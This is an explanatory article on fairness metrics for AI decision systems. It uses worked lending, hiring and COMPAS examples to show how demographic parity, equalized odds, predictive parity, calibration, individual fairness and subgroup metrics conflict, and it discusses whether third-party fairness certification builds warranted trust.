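# Fairness metrics for AI systems: how they are computed, why they conflict, and whether certification builds trust

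## Background: decisions, errors, audits and trust

A fairness metric is a number, computed from an AI system's outputs, that compares how the system treats different people or groups. Lenders, employers and courts use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or bail. They and their critics can use a metric to check whether a protected group fares worse. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as sex or ethnicity, that discrimination law or policy covers. A system can pass one metric and fail another. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes by Procaccia and de Raaij (2026), points out that researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness over the past decade without agreeing on a right one.

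Third-party certification comes from product and management standards. A body independent of both maker and buyer examines something and formally states that it meets a published standard. The hope for fairness certification is that a certificate can substitute for measurements that most people cannot make themselves.

### From data to a decision

Many of these systems work in two steps. In lending, for example, a model takes what a lender knows about an applicant (income, debts, payment history) and returns a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender then approves applicants who score at or above a threshold and declines the rest. In the United States, FICO credit scores run from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly set the threshold for prime-rate loans at 620, which Procaccia and de Raaij equate with a default rate of 18%.

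The threshold depends on the losses that errors cause. Suppose a bank earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $3,000 on one that is not. Lending to someone who will repay with probability *p* is profitable on average when 1,000*p* > 3,000(1 − *p*), or *p* > 75%. If the loss on a bad loan doubles, the cutoff rises to about 86%, and some applicants who would have been approved are refused, although nothing about them or their scores has changed. More generally, once someone has assigned a loss to each kind of error, the rule with the lowest average loss is always a single cutoff on the true probability. This result appears in course notes from the University of Toronto, which credit it to Corbett-Davies and colleagues. According to the notes, people disagree about whether to frame the problem this way.

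### Sorting decisions into right and wrong

A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes. For a lender, approving someone who repays is a true positive, and approving someone who defaults is a false positive. Declining someone who would have repaid is a false negative, and declining someone who would have defaulted is a true negative. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the decision, and "true" and "false" refer to whether it was correct.

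Take a lender whose model scores 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 500 would repay, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 200 would. In both groups it approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. Counting the results gives what statisticians call a confusion table:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Approved, would not repay (false positives) | 100 | 160 |
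| Declined, would repay (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Declined, would not repay (true negatives) | 400 | 640 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Nearly every group fairness metric compares rates calculated from such a table. In the formulas below, *Y* = 1 means the applicant would repay, *Ŷ* = 1 means the lender approves, and the vertical bar means "given that".

| Rate | Formula | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
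|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | P(*Y* = 1) | would repay ÷ all applicants | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate | P(*Ŷ* = 1) | approved ÷ all applicants | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate | P(*Ŷ* = 1 \| *Y* = 1) | true positives ÷ all who would repay | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | P(*Ŷ* = 1 \| *Y* = 0) | false positives ÷ all who would not repay | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | P(*Y* = 1 \| *Ŷ* = 1) | true positives ÷ all approved | 80% | 50% |

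The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because they share a numerator, the number of people who get a loan and repay it. The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay that get a loan, which matters to creditworthy applicants. Lenders care more about the positive predictive value, the share of loans that are repaid. In group A both are 80% because the number of people who would repay happens to equal the number approved. In group B, 200 people would repay and 320 get loans, so the two rates differ.

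This lender makes errors at the same rates in both groups and is right about 80% of applicants in each, yet half of its approved borrowers in group B default, compared with a fifth in group A. The difference arises because the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of applicants who would repay. Group B has 800 people who would not repay, and the model wrongly approves 20% of them, or 160, which is as many as the good borrowers it approves in that group.

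A model can also look even-handed by one measure and not by another. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online tutorial, trains a hiring model on invented data and finds similar positive predictive values: 77% for women, 81% for men and 82% for non-binary applicants. But the model wrongly rejects 26% of the suitable women, 19% of the suitable men and 36% of the suitable non-binary applicants.

A real lender cannot fill in the bottom half of a table like this because it learns only whether the people it approves repay. Its counts of false and true negatives therefore come from estimates or from test data from elsewhere.

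The other caution is that a "positive" may be a benefit or a burden. In the lending example it is a loan. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University use the opposite convention, where *Y* = 1 is a bad outcome such as a re-arrest or a default. Under that convention, the 100 creditworthy people in group A whom the lender turned away become false positives. The best-known example of a burdensome positive is the higher-risk label given by COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found, in figures that Procaccia and de Raaij reproduce, that 44.9% of the African American defendants who did not reoffend had received a higher-risk label, against 23.5% of the white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7% of the white defendants and 28.0% of the African American defendants had received a lower-risk label. A high false positive rate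 in this case means that more people face harsher treatment for crimes they did not go on to commit. In lending it means that more people get loans they cannot repay, a different kind of harm that falls on the lender and perhaps the borrower. Anyone who compares false positive rates across studies without checking which outcome counts as positive can conclude that the wrong group is being treated unfairly.

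### Testing, auditing, certifying, accrediting

An applicant in group B cannot work out any of these rates, because she sees only the decision on her own application and the lender holds the records of all 2,000 applicants. Either the lender reports the rates itself or someone else gets access to the records. *Conformity assessment* (2020) provides the standard vocabulary for both arrangements. It comes from ISO and IEC, the two bodies that write most international technical standards.

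In that vocabulary, testing means determining a characteristic of something by following a procedure. Computing group B's true positive rate on a set of past applications is a test. It is internal testing when the lender's own staff do it, and the result is a number with no judgment of whether it is acceptable. An audit gathers information and evaluates it objectively against requirements stated in advance. For example, a test might show that the true positive rate is 80% for both groups, and an audit might conclude that the rates differ by less than the five points the lender's policy allows.

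AI researchers use the word "audit" more loosely. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" mainly for checks on a system's outcomes, usually after release, and "assurance" for a broader, more constructive examination that also covers how an organisation built the system. They acknowledge that other researchers call both audits.

The value of an audit depends on who performs it as well as what it examines. ISO/IEC call an assessment first-party when the provider performs it, second-party when a buyer or someone else with a user's interest does, and third-party when the examiner is independent of the provider and has no such interest. If a consultant acts for the lender and under its control, the work is still first-party. Insiders can see the data and code but have a stake in the result, while outsiders lack that stake but often lack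 access too. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that companies find internal audits useful for improving a product, but that the public and other outside parties do not regard them as credible or independent.

Certification is a third party's statement, after reviewing the evidence, that the lender's model meets the requirements. If the lender makes the same statement itself, it is called a "declaration". Neither is a legal guarantee. Accreditation is an authoritative body's statement that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

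Practice in AI does not yet match these terms. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification, and over half did not specify who the auditor should be. Most were proposals rather than completed audits, so the figures describe a young research field better than the work of commercial auditors. Commercial practice also had gaps. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), certifications of competence in AI assurance existed, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issued any of them. UKAS has since described work to accredit bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems.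 Such a certificate covers how a company runs its AI work, not the error rates of a particular lending model.

### Trust and trustworthiness

People usually defend certificates by saying that they build trust, which conflates trust with trustworthiness, two things researchers carefully distinguish. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) uses the most common definition of trust, from the automation researchers Lee and See, which is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions under uncertainty. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and concerns how well it does its task and meets its users' needs. The goal in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, by Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), is for users to trust a model as much as it deserves and no more. Researchers call this calibrated trust, and they call trusting a model too much overtrust and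 trusting it too little undertrust.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on financial and other audits, gives examples of misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust: professionals handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents refused a sound measles vaccine for their children. She also explains why public debate focuses on trust when it should focus on trustworthiness. Trust is easy to measure because pollsters can simply ask people about it. A 2007 poll found that 90% of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, but nobody can learn from this whether a given doctor is honest. It is hard to measure whether people are trustworthy, partly because those who aren't have to hide it.

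O'Neill concludes that audit should be linked to trust only because a good audit can reveal who merits it. An audit that leads people to trust the untrustworthy is worse than none. She judges any system of accountability by whether it makes those under scrutiny behave better and whether it gives non-experts evidence they can use. She thinks many systems fail the second test. She also observes that trust in the institutions concerned fell during two or three decades of increasingly elaborate accountability. This correlation could have many causes, and she notes that it has received little investigation, but it casts some doubt on the view that more auditing automatically means more trust.

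The distinction also determines what counts as evidence. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so the usual experiment makes a system better or worse and measures whether people's reliance changes accordingly. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that many studies instead ask participants for one overall rating of trust, although calibration is a relation between trust and what the system can do. A study in which a certification seal raises the average rating therefore shows that the seal is persuasive, but showing that it helps people calibrate their trust would also require including bad systems and finding that participants trust them less.

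*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers still disagree about whether the concept of trust applies to AI at all. It also describes a philosophical tradition in which trusting someone essentially involves being unable to monitor them. On that view, an audit partly replaces trust. Whether or not "trust" is the right word, an applicant who relies on a certificate has to judge the certifier's competence and honesty instead of the lender's model. Accreditation is meant to establish whether the certifier is competent and honest.

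### What a fairness certificate rests on

A fairness audit needs requirements stated in advance, at least partly as numbers. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) describes the three steps in the Indian government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre standard for rating the fairness of AI systems: assessing the risk of bias with a questionnaire, choosing the fairness metrics and thresholds, and then testing the system to compute a Fairness Score, which depends on the metrics chosen.

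Their own software for applying the standard shows how much a fairness score can depend on its definition. It computes a Bias Index, a kind of average distance between a model's metrics and those of a baseline model that the evaluator has designated as fair, and subtracts the combined result from 1. The baseline therefore scores a perfect 1 whatever its own disparities. In a demonstration on COMPAS data, Prakash and colleagues trained the baseline to equalise selection rates between groups, yet they report a selection-rate gap of 0.187 for it, larger than the 0.106 they report for the model meant to illustrate racial bias. A high score means that a model resembles the baseline, which may not be how a reader of the certificate would interpret it.

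The choice matters just as much for the lender with 2,000 applicants. A certifier whose standard requires equal true and false positive rates would pass the lender. One that requires approvals to be equally reliable in both groups would fail it, because they are 80% reliable in one group and 50% in the other. One that compares approval rates would find that the lender approved 50% of the first group and 32% of the second. All three certifiers could be competent, independent and accredited, and none would have made a mistake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the safety of the most advanced AI models, borrows the accounting term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower job the auditor does. An applicant who sees only the word "fair" on a seal cannot tell which of the three standards the lender met.

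## Metrics that compare groups

The three certifiers reach different verdicts on the lender because each compares a different rate. Their tests correspond to the three main families of group metrics, which require that groups have equal selection rates, equal error rates, or predictions that mean the same thing for each group. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies and found that research concentrates on group metrics, of which demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds are the best known.

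Most of these metrics need only three columns of data: each person's group, the decision and the eventual outcome. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such metrics "oblivious" because they ignore the model's inputs and inner workings. An auditor can therefore compute them without seeing the code. But the paper also proves that two systems can produce identical columns for reasons that people would judge very differently, and no oblivious metric can distinguish between them.

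The table gives the formulas and the lender's results. *G* stands for the applicant's group, *S* for the model's score, and the other symbols have the same meanings as before.

| Metric | What must be equal in every group | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(*Ŷ* = 1 \| *G*) | 50% | 32% | Fails |
| Equal opportunity | P(*Ŷ* = 1 \| *Y* = 1, *G*) | 80% | 80% | Passes |
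| Equal false positive rates | P(*Ŷ* = 1 \| *Y* = 0, *G*) | 20% | 20% | Passes |
| Equalized odds | both of the two rates above | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% | Passes |
| Accuracy parity | P(*Ŷ* = *Y* \| *G*) | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| Predictive parity | P(*Y* = 1 \| *Ŷ* = 1, *G*) | 80% | 50% | Fails |
| Calibration within groups | P(*Y* = 1 \| *S* = *s*, *G*) = *s* for every score *s* | needs scores | needs scores | – |

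### Equal selection

Demographic parity holds when every group has the same selection rate. The lender's two rates are 18 percentage points apart, and dividing the lower by the higher gives the impact ratio, 0.64.

The metric's main attraction is that its formula does not include the outcome *Y*. A regulator can compute it from decisions alone, without guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. It also suits anyone who suspects that repayment records reflect past discrimination, since it does not use them. It protects applicants from groups that have been getting fewer loans, whether or not they can afford one.

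Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections from earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. One is that demographic parity lets a decision-maker choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. Suppose the lender keeps its model for group A and approves half of group B by lottery. Both selection rates are now 50%, so demographic parity holds. But the lottery gives loans to only 100 of the 200 creditworthy people in group B, compared with 160 under the model, and to 400 people who will default. This is worse for group B. Hardt and colleagues point out that careless selection can also happen without ill will, when a developer has little training data on one group and the model is close to guessing.

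The other objection is that a perfect model can fail. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would approve only the 500 people in group A and the 200 in group B who would repay. Its impact ratio would be 0.40, lower than the 0.64 of the lender that makes mistakes.

A partial fix is to compare only people who are alike in some respect that justifies different outcomes. *Group Fairness Metrics* calls this conditional demographic parity and illustrates it with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall acceptance rate than men. Women had applied more often to competitive programmes that rejected most applicants of both sexes, and within programmes, by the tutorial's account, they did better than men. Equalising the overall rates would have penalised men because women applied more often to competitive programmes.

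A gap can remain after conditioning. Among applicants with the top test score, the tutorial's invented hiring model still selects 56% of the men, 35% of the women and 23% of the non-binary applicants. The last figure is 5 people out of 22, so one more hire would raise it by more than four points. Someone also has to decide which differences justify a gap. If an employer has steered women away from well-paid jobs, comparing women and men in the same job hides the effect of that steering.

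### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio became prominent through American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded black applicants. The Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act barred such practices even without discriminatory intent, a doctrine known as disparate impact. The ruling left open how large a disparity had to be to draw official scrutiny. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*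 (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, recounts this history.

Under the guidelines, in the text that the EEOC (2024) kept in the federal regulations, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. They generally do not treat a rate above four-fifths as such evidence. An employer that hired 50% of one group and 32% of another would fall short, and would need to hire at least 40% of the second group to reach the line. (The guidelines cover employment, so they would not apply to the lender itself.)

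The word "generally" matters because the same paragraph allows exceptions. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference could be due to chance, or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual pool of candidates.

Two hypothetical employers show why the exceptions are needed. The first hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women. Its impact ratio is 0.70, below the 0.80 threshold, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.80, and chance alone could easily produce a gap this size. The second hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women. Its ratio of 0.84 is above the threshold, although 800 fewer women than men were hired and the gap is about eleven times its standard error, far too large to attribute to chance.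 A rule based only on the ratio would flag the first employer but not the second, where the evidence of a disparity is stronger.

There is no statistical reason to treat 80% as the point where unfairness begins. *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, a discussion of the guidelines for people who validate employment tests, calls the threshold an arbitrary rule of thumb. The guidelines' section on the threshold mentions statistical significance twice, contrary to the paper's claim that it leaves this out, but does not specify a test or a minimum sample size.

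A low ratio does not settle a case either. Under Title VII, a challenger must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the challenger can respond that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. A physical test for firefighters might produce a ratio of 0.5 and still be upheld. Software that reports a ratio above 0.8 as "compliant" therefore overstates what the rule establishes.

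The four-fifths rule lost much of its official backing in 2026. On 9 June the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability for unequal effects whether or not intentional discrimination is likely, and so push employers towards race-based decisions. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December to drop the rule too, but that disparate-impact liability under Title VII remains. The June opinion did not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The ratio is also still used outside federal enforcement, for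 example in New York City's disclosure law for automated hiring tools.

### Equal errors

Metrics in the second family take the outcome into account. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds, which requires that people who would repay be approved at the same rate in every group, and likewise for people who would default. The lender meets this requirement, as does any perfect model, so equalized odds avoids the second objection to demographic parity.

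They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. It protects creditworthy applicants but places no condition on how the lender treats everyone else. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends it when wrongful refusals are the main worry.

Equal opportunity doesn't require equal treatment of uncreditworthy applicants, which leaves room for abuse. A lender that earns its money from late fees and seized collateral could approve 80% of creditworthy applicants in both groups, but 20% of the uncreditworthy in group A and 90% of them in group B. It would satisfy equal opportunity exactly while making 100 bad loans in group A and 720 in group B.

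The name "equal opportunity" causes some confusion. The University of Toronto notes use it for equal *false* positive rates because they code reoffending as *Y* = 1 in their running example, COMPAS. Hardt and colleagues assume that *Y* = 1 is the favourable outcome, such as repaying a loan. Both versions compare how often the system correctly predicted a good outcome for people who had one, and differ only in how they code *Y*. But software that computes "equal opportunity" on COMPAS data with the wrong coding will compare the defendants who did reoffend.

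ProPublica criticized COMPAS for having unequal false positive rates across groups. Equal false positive rates matter most to people who face an undeserved burden, such as defendants who would not have reoffended. But an institution can lower a false positive rate by enlarging its denominator. Suppose one group has 100 defendants who would not reoffend, and a tool labels 45 of them high-risk, a rate of 45%. The police then start arresting people from that group for trivial offences, which brings in another 100 defendants who would not reoffend. The tool correctly labels all of them low-risk, so the false positive rate halves to 22.5%. The original 45 are still labelled high-risk, and 100 more people have been through the courts.

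Equalized odds blocks the late-fee lender because it covers both kinds of error. But a decision-maker can satisfy it by making worse decisions, as Hardt and colleagues' method for achieving it shows. The method leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its decisions afterwards, using only the model's output, the person's group and sometimes a random draw. For each group, it works out which pairs of true and false positive rates such an adjustment can reach. It then picks the pair with the lowest total loss among those every group can reach.

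Suppose the lender's original model had been more accurate for group A, approving 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not, against 80% and 20% in group B. Reshuffling the existing decisions cannot make group B's rates as good as group A's, because the model lacks the information, but it can make group A's rates as bad as group B's. If the two kinds of error cost the same, the method does this by reversing one in eight of the lender's decisions in group A at random. As a result, 50 fewer creditworthy people in group A get loans, 50 more people in group A who will default get them, and nothing changes for group B.

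The resulting counts are the same as those in the lending example. The lender could therefore have satisfied equalized odds by making a better model worse, and nobody could tell from the rates.

Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive for the lender to collect better data about the minority, because a model that works poorly on that group now costs the lender money on everyone. Whether the lender does so depends on what the data would cost, and until it does, the people wrongly refused in group A bear some of the loss. When a model produces scores, the method can meet equal opportunity without random draws by setting a different cutoff for each group. The lender still needs to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

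Accuracy parity, which the University of Toronto notes also list, requires only that decisions be correct equally often for both groups. The lender meets this requirement, but it would also meet it if it kept its model for group A and refused everyone in group B. Those refusals would be correct 80% of the time, since 800 of the 1,000 people in group B would not repay. Accuracy parity therefore offers poor protection when one outcome is much more common than the other.

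### Equal meaning of a prediction

The third family of metrics measures how often decisions prove correct. Predictive parity requires approvals to be equally reliable in every group, and the lender's are not. Its refusals are also less reliable in group A, where 80% are correct, than in group B, where 94% are (640 of 680).

Equal reliability mainly benefits whoever has to act on the prediction. If the lender earns $1,000 on a good loan and loses $3,000 on a bad one, as in the earlier example, it makes an average of $200 per loan in group A and loses an average of $1,000 per loan in group B. The lender then has reason to distrust its own approvals in group B and to ask those applicants for a guarantor or charge them more, so creditworthy borrowers in that group would face stricter terms because of the model's mistakes.

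Yet predictive parity does not protect applicants who are rejected. The lender could restore it by approving 20 applicants in group B, of whom 16 repay. In both groups, 80% of approved applicants would then repay, but 184 of the 200 creditworthy people in group B would be denied loans.

Calibration within groups applies the same idea to scores. Among people with a score of 70%, about 70% should repay in each group. *Group Fairness Metrics* defines a looser version, equal calibration, which requires only that people with the same score repay equally often in each group, even if the score doesn't match that rate. If half of the applicants with a score of 70% repay in each group, the score is equally misleading for both groups but passes the looser test.

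Few people share exactly the same score, so analysts divide the scale into bins, for example five. For each group, they compare the average score of the applicants in each bin with the share of those applicants who had the outcome. On a graph of these two values, the points for a well-calibrated score lie along the diagonal. The table shows invented results for a perfectly calibrated score, with the same base rates as before.

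| Score band | Average score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 10% | 200 | 20 | 700 | 70 |
| 20–40% | 30% | 200 | 60 | 170 | 51 |
| 40–60% | 50% | 200 | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| 60–80% | 70% | 200 | 140 | 50 | 35 |
| 80–100% | 90% | 200 | 180 | 10 | 9 |

The choice of bands affects the result. The top band for group B holds ten people, and one more default would cut its repayment rate from 90% to 80%. Wider bands would hold more people but could hide errors in the scores. Suppose that in the 60–80% band the scores average 78% in group A and 62% in group B, and 70% of each group repays. The repayment rates match, although the model has overrated group A and underrated group B. Comparing each group's average score with its repayment rate would reveal the error.

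A perfectly calibrated model can still violate predictive parity once someone applies a cutoff. If the lender in the table approves everyone who scores above 60%, it approves 400 people in group A, of whom 320 repay (80%), and 60 in group B, of whom 44 repay (73%). Applicants with the same score are equally likely to repay in both groups, but a smaller share of group B's approved applicants are in the top band. The true positive rates are much further apart, at 64% and 22%. Theorems show that an imperfect model cannot satisfy all of these metrics at once when base rates differ.

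Calibration by one trait also doesn't guarantee calibration by another. The developer of COMPAS defended it by arguing that its scores were equally predictive across racial groups. But the University of Toronto notes report that women reoffended less often than men with the same score, so a judge who took the scores at face value would overestimate women's risk relative to men's.

The worst failing of calibration is that a lender can achieve it while ignoring information about individual applicants. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants in group B would repay. If the lender ignored everyone's payment history and gave all 1,000 a score of 20%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the lender would refuse all 200 creditworthy applicants because of their group's average.

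### Differences, ratios and worst cases

Published results often reduce a table of rates to one number, and the choice of number can make the same rates look mild or alarming. The hiring model in *Group Fairness Metrics* selects 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants. The largest difference between any two groups is 12 percentage points, and the smallest ratio is 0.48. The model would pass a test that allows differences of up to 20 points but fail the four-fifths rule.

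The difference and the ratio diverge most when few people are selected. If an employer interviews 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is one percentage point and the ratio is 0.50. If it interviews 60% and 59%, the difference is still one point but the ratio is 0.98. With 10,000 applicants in each group, both gaps amount to 100 interviews. The difference measures how many people the gap affects, while the ratio measures how much worse one person's chances are. Someone whose chances have halved has reason to care, even if those chances were already low.

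Ratios have two practical defects. First, they are unstable when selection rates are low. If each group has 200 applicants, and 4 from the first group and 2 from the second get interviews, the ratio is 0.50. One more interview for the second group raises it to 0.75. Second, ratios depend on which decision the analyst counts. In the same example, the original interview rates of 2% and 1% give a ratio of 0.50, but the rejection rates of 98% and 99% give 0.99, even though the difference is one percentage point in both cases.

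Metrics with several parts are usually summarized by the worst one. The tutorial computes equalized odds as the larger of two gaps. In its hiring model, false positive rates range from 2.3% to 5.5% across groups, a gap of about 3 points, and false negative rates range from 18.9% to 35.7%, a gap of about 17 points, so it reports 0.17. Averaging the two gaps, an alternative the tutorial mentions, would give 0.10. Using ratios instead of differences would make the false positive disparity the larger one, because the lowest false positive rate is 0.41 of the highest, while the lowest false negative rate is 0.53 of the highest. An auditor using differences would therefore have the developer fix wrongful rejections first, while one using ratios would start with wrongful acceptances.

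None of these summaries identifies the groups involved, so the tutorial recommends reading the full table of rates by group. An auditor can also report the figure for the worst-served group, which in the hiring example is a true positive rate of 64% for non-binary applicants. Unlike a gap, this figure does not improve when an employer treats everyone else worse.

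## Metrics that compare individuals, subgroups and causes

Under the lottery that equalises the lender's selection rates, an applicant in group B with a flawless payment record has a 50% chance of a loan, while an applicant in group A with the same record is almost certain to get one. The group rates are equal despite this difference, so researchers have proposed metrics that compare pairs of similar people, many small groups, or each person with a hypothetical version of the same person. These metrics require an input that the group metrics don't (a measure of similarity, a list of groups or a theory of causes), and most of the disputes are about who should supply it.

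### Similar people, similar decisions

Individual fairness requires that people who are alike for the purposes of a decision get similar decisions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this into an inequality. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how different applicants *x* and *y* are with respect to the task, and let *M*(*x*) be the probabilities of each possible decision about *x*. The system is fair if, for every pair of applicants,

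*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast an output may change as the input changes. For a yes-or-no decision, *D* can simply be the difference between the two approval probabilities. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 65% and 75%.

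An ordinary credit cutoff can fail this test. If a regulator decides that each credit-score point adds 0.01 to the distance between applicants, up to a maximum of 1, then applicants with scores of 619 and 621 are only 0.02 apart. Yet a cutoff at 620 always rejects the first and always approves the second. To comply, the lender would have to raise the probability of approval gradually, perhaps from 0% at 570 to 100% at 670, and decide at random for scores in between. Applicants in that range may not find this fairer than a cutoff.

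Treating everyone identically always satisfies the condition, so Dwork and colleagues add a loss function that gives the lender's cost for each decision about each person. They then look for the lowest-cost system that satisfies every inequality. A computer can solve this kind of problem efficiently, although even 2,000 applicants make 1,999,000 pairs.

The result depends heavily on *d*. A lender that refuses women who took time out to raise children and approves men with unbroken careers can pass the test if *d* treats a gap in employment as a large difference, but fails if *d* disregards such gaps. Dwork and colleagues call the availability of a suitable distance one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Because they distrust the company making the decisions, they expect a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They also want it to be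 public and open to revision. An outsider could then certify a system against it, even if the distance relied on data that the system never used.

Agreeing on a distance between individuals is hard. Procaccia and de Raaij suggest asking random people how similar two individuals seem and having a computer learn a distance from the answers. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal to use a human arbiter. Either method would carry over any prejudices those people hold about who resembles whom. According to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), it may also be infeasible to write down a suitable distance for a very large population, and checking a sample of pairs cannot guarantee that the inequality holds for the rest.

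Even a widely accepted distance can allow discrimination against a group. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up 10% of the population. Nine-tenths of its members have low credit scores, as do one-tenth of everyone else. The distance between low and high scores is large, so a company may treat people with low scores very differently from people with high scores. A company that wants no minority customers can show a hostile advertisement to everyone with a low score. It could drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority while treating similar people identically. The inequality guarantees nearly equal selection rates only when the two groups have similar distributions of scores. Dwork and colleagues consider adjusting the distance when unequal access to resources has held a group back, so that the group's strongest applicants count as similar to the strongest applicants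 from other groups.

An auditor who has no agreed distance can compute a consistency score instead. For each applicant, the auditor finds the *k* applicants with the most similar recorded features, say five, and compares their decisions, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0:

consistency = 1 − the average of |applicant's decision − mean decision of the *k* nearest neighbours|

If three of an approved applicant's five neighbours are also approved, that applicant contributes a gap of |1 − 0.6| = 0.4. The score is 1 if everyone gets the same decision as their neighbours.

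This metric takes little computation and needs no repayment records, but it still relies on a distance between applicants, which depends on how the features are chosen and scaled. Unless the auditor rescales them, a $1,000 difference in income will outweigh a 20-year difference in age. A more serious failure can occur if the features include the applicant's district and the two groups live in different districts. The nearest neighbours of people in group B may then all be in group B, and a lender that refused all of them and approved everyone in group A would get a perfect score.

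### Groups within groups

The table shows an invented employer that selects 400 of 1,000 applicants.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 140 of 400 (35%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| Ethnic minority | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Total | 200 of 500 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

Separate audits by sex and by ethnicity would each find an impact ratio of exactly 1, even though minority women are selected a third as often as minority men. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The fairness problem can arise without intent, because equalising rates by sex and by ethnicity only makes the totals match. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later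 experiments in which common fairness algorithms frequently met fairness criteria for single traits but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of traits.

Auditors can check combined groups, but *d* yes-or-no traits produce 2ᵈ of them. Kearns and colleagues cite a Facebook policy on hate speech that listed eight protected attributes, which would make 256 combinations even if each had only two values. If an employer had 2,048 applicants spread evenly across those groups, each group would have eight. If the employer picked 40% of applicants at random, the chance that nobody in a given group was picked would be 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%, so about four of the 256 groups would have a selection rate of zero by luck. An auditor who looks for the worst-treated group will therefore find one even when selection is random. An imperfect system also can't be fair to every conceivable group,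 since it is always "unfair" to the set of people it got wrong.

Kearns and colleagues deal with this by fixing in advance the rules that can define a group and by weighting each gap by the group's size. For selection rates, a system passes at tolerance γ if, for every group *g* on the list,

(share of the population in *g*) × |selection rate in *g* − overall selection rate| ≤ γ.

Minority women in the table score 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, and majority men score 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. The scores match because the employer selected 20 fewer people from each group than it would have at the average rate. The weighting keeps chance results in tiny groups from dominating, since a group of eight with nobody selected scores only about 0.0016. As a result, the amount of data an auditor needs grows with the number of traits instead of the number of groups. But an employer who refused all eight people on purpose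 would also score 0.0016, so a certificate based on this measure would give members of small groups very little assurance.

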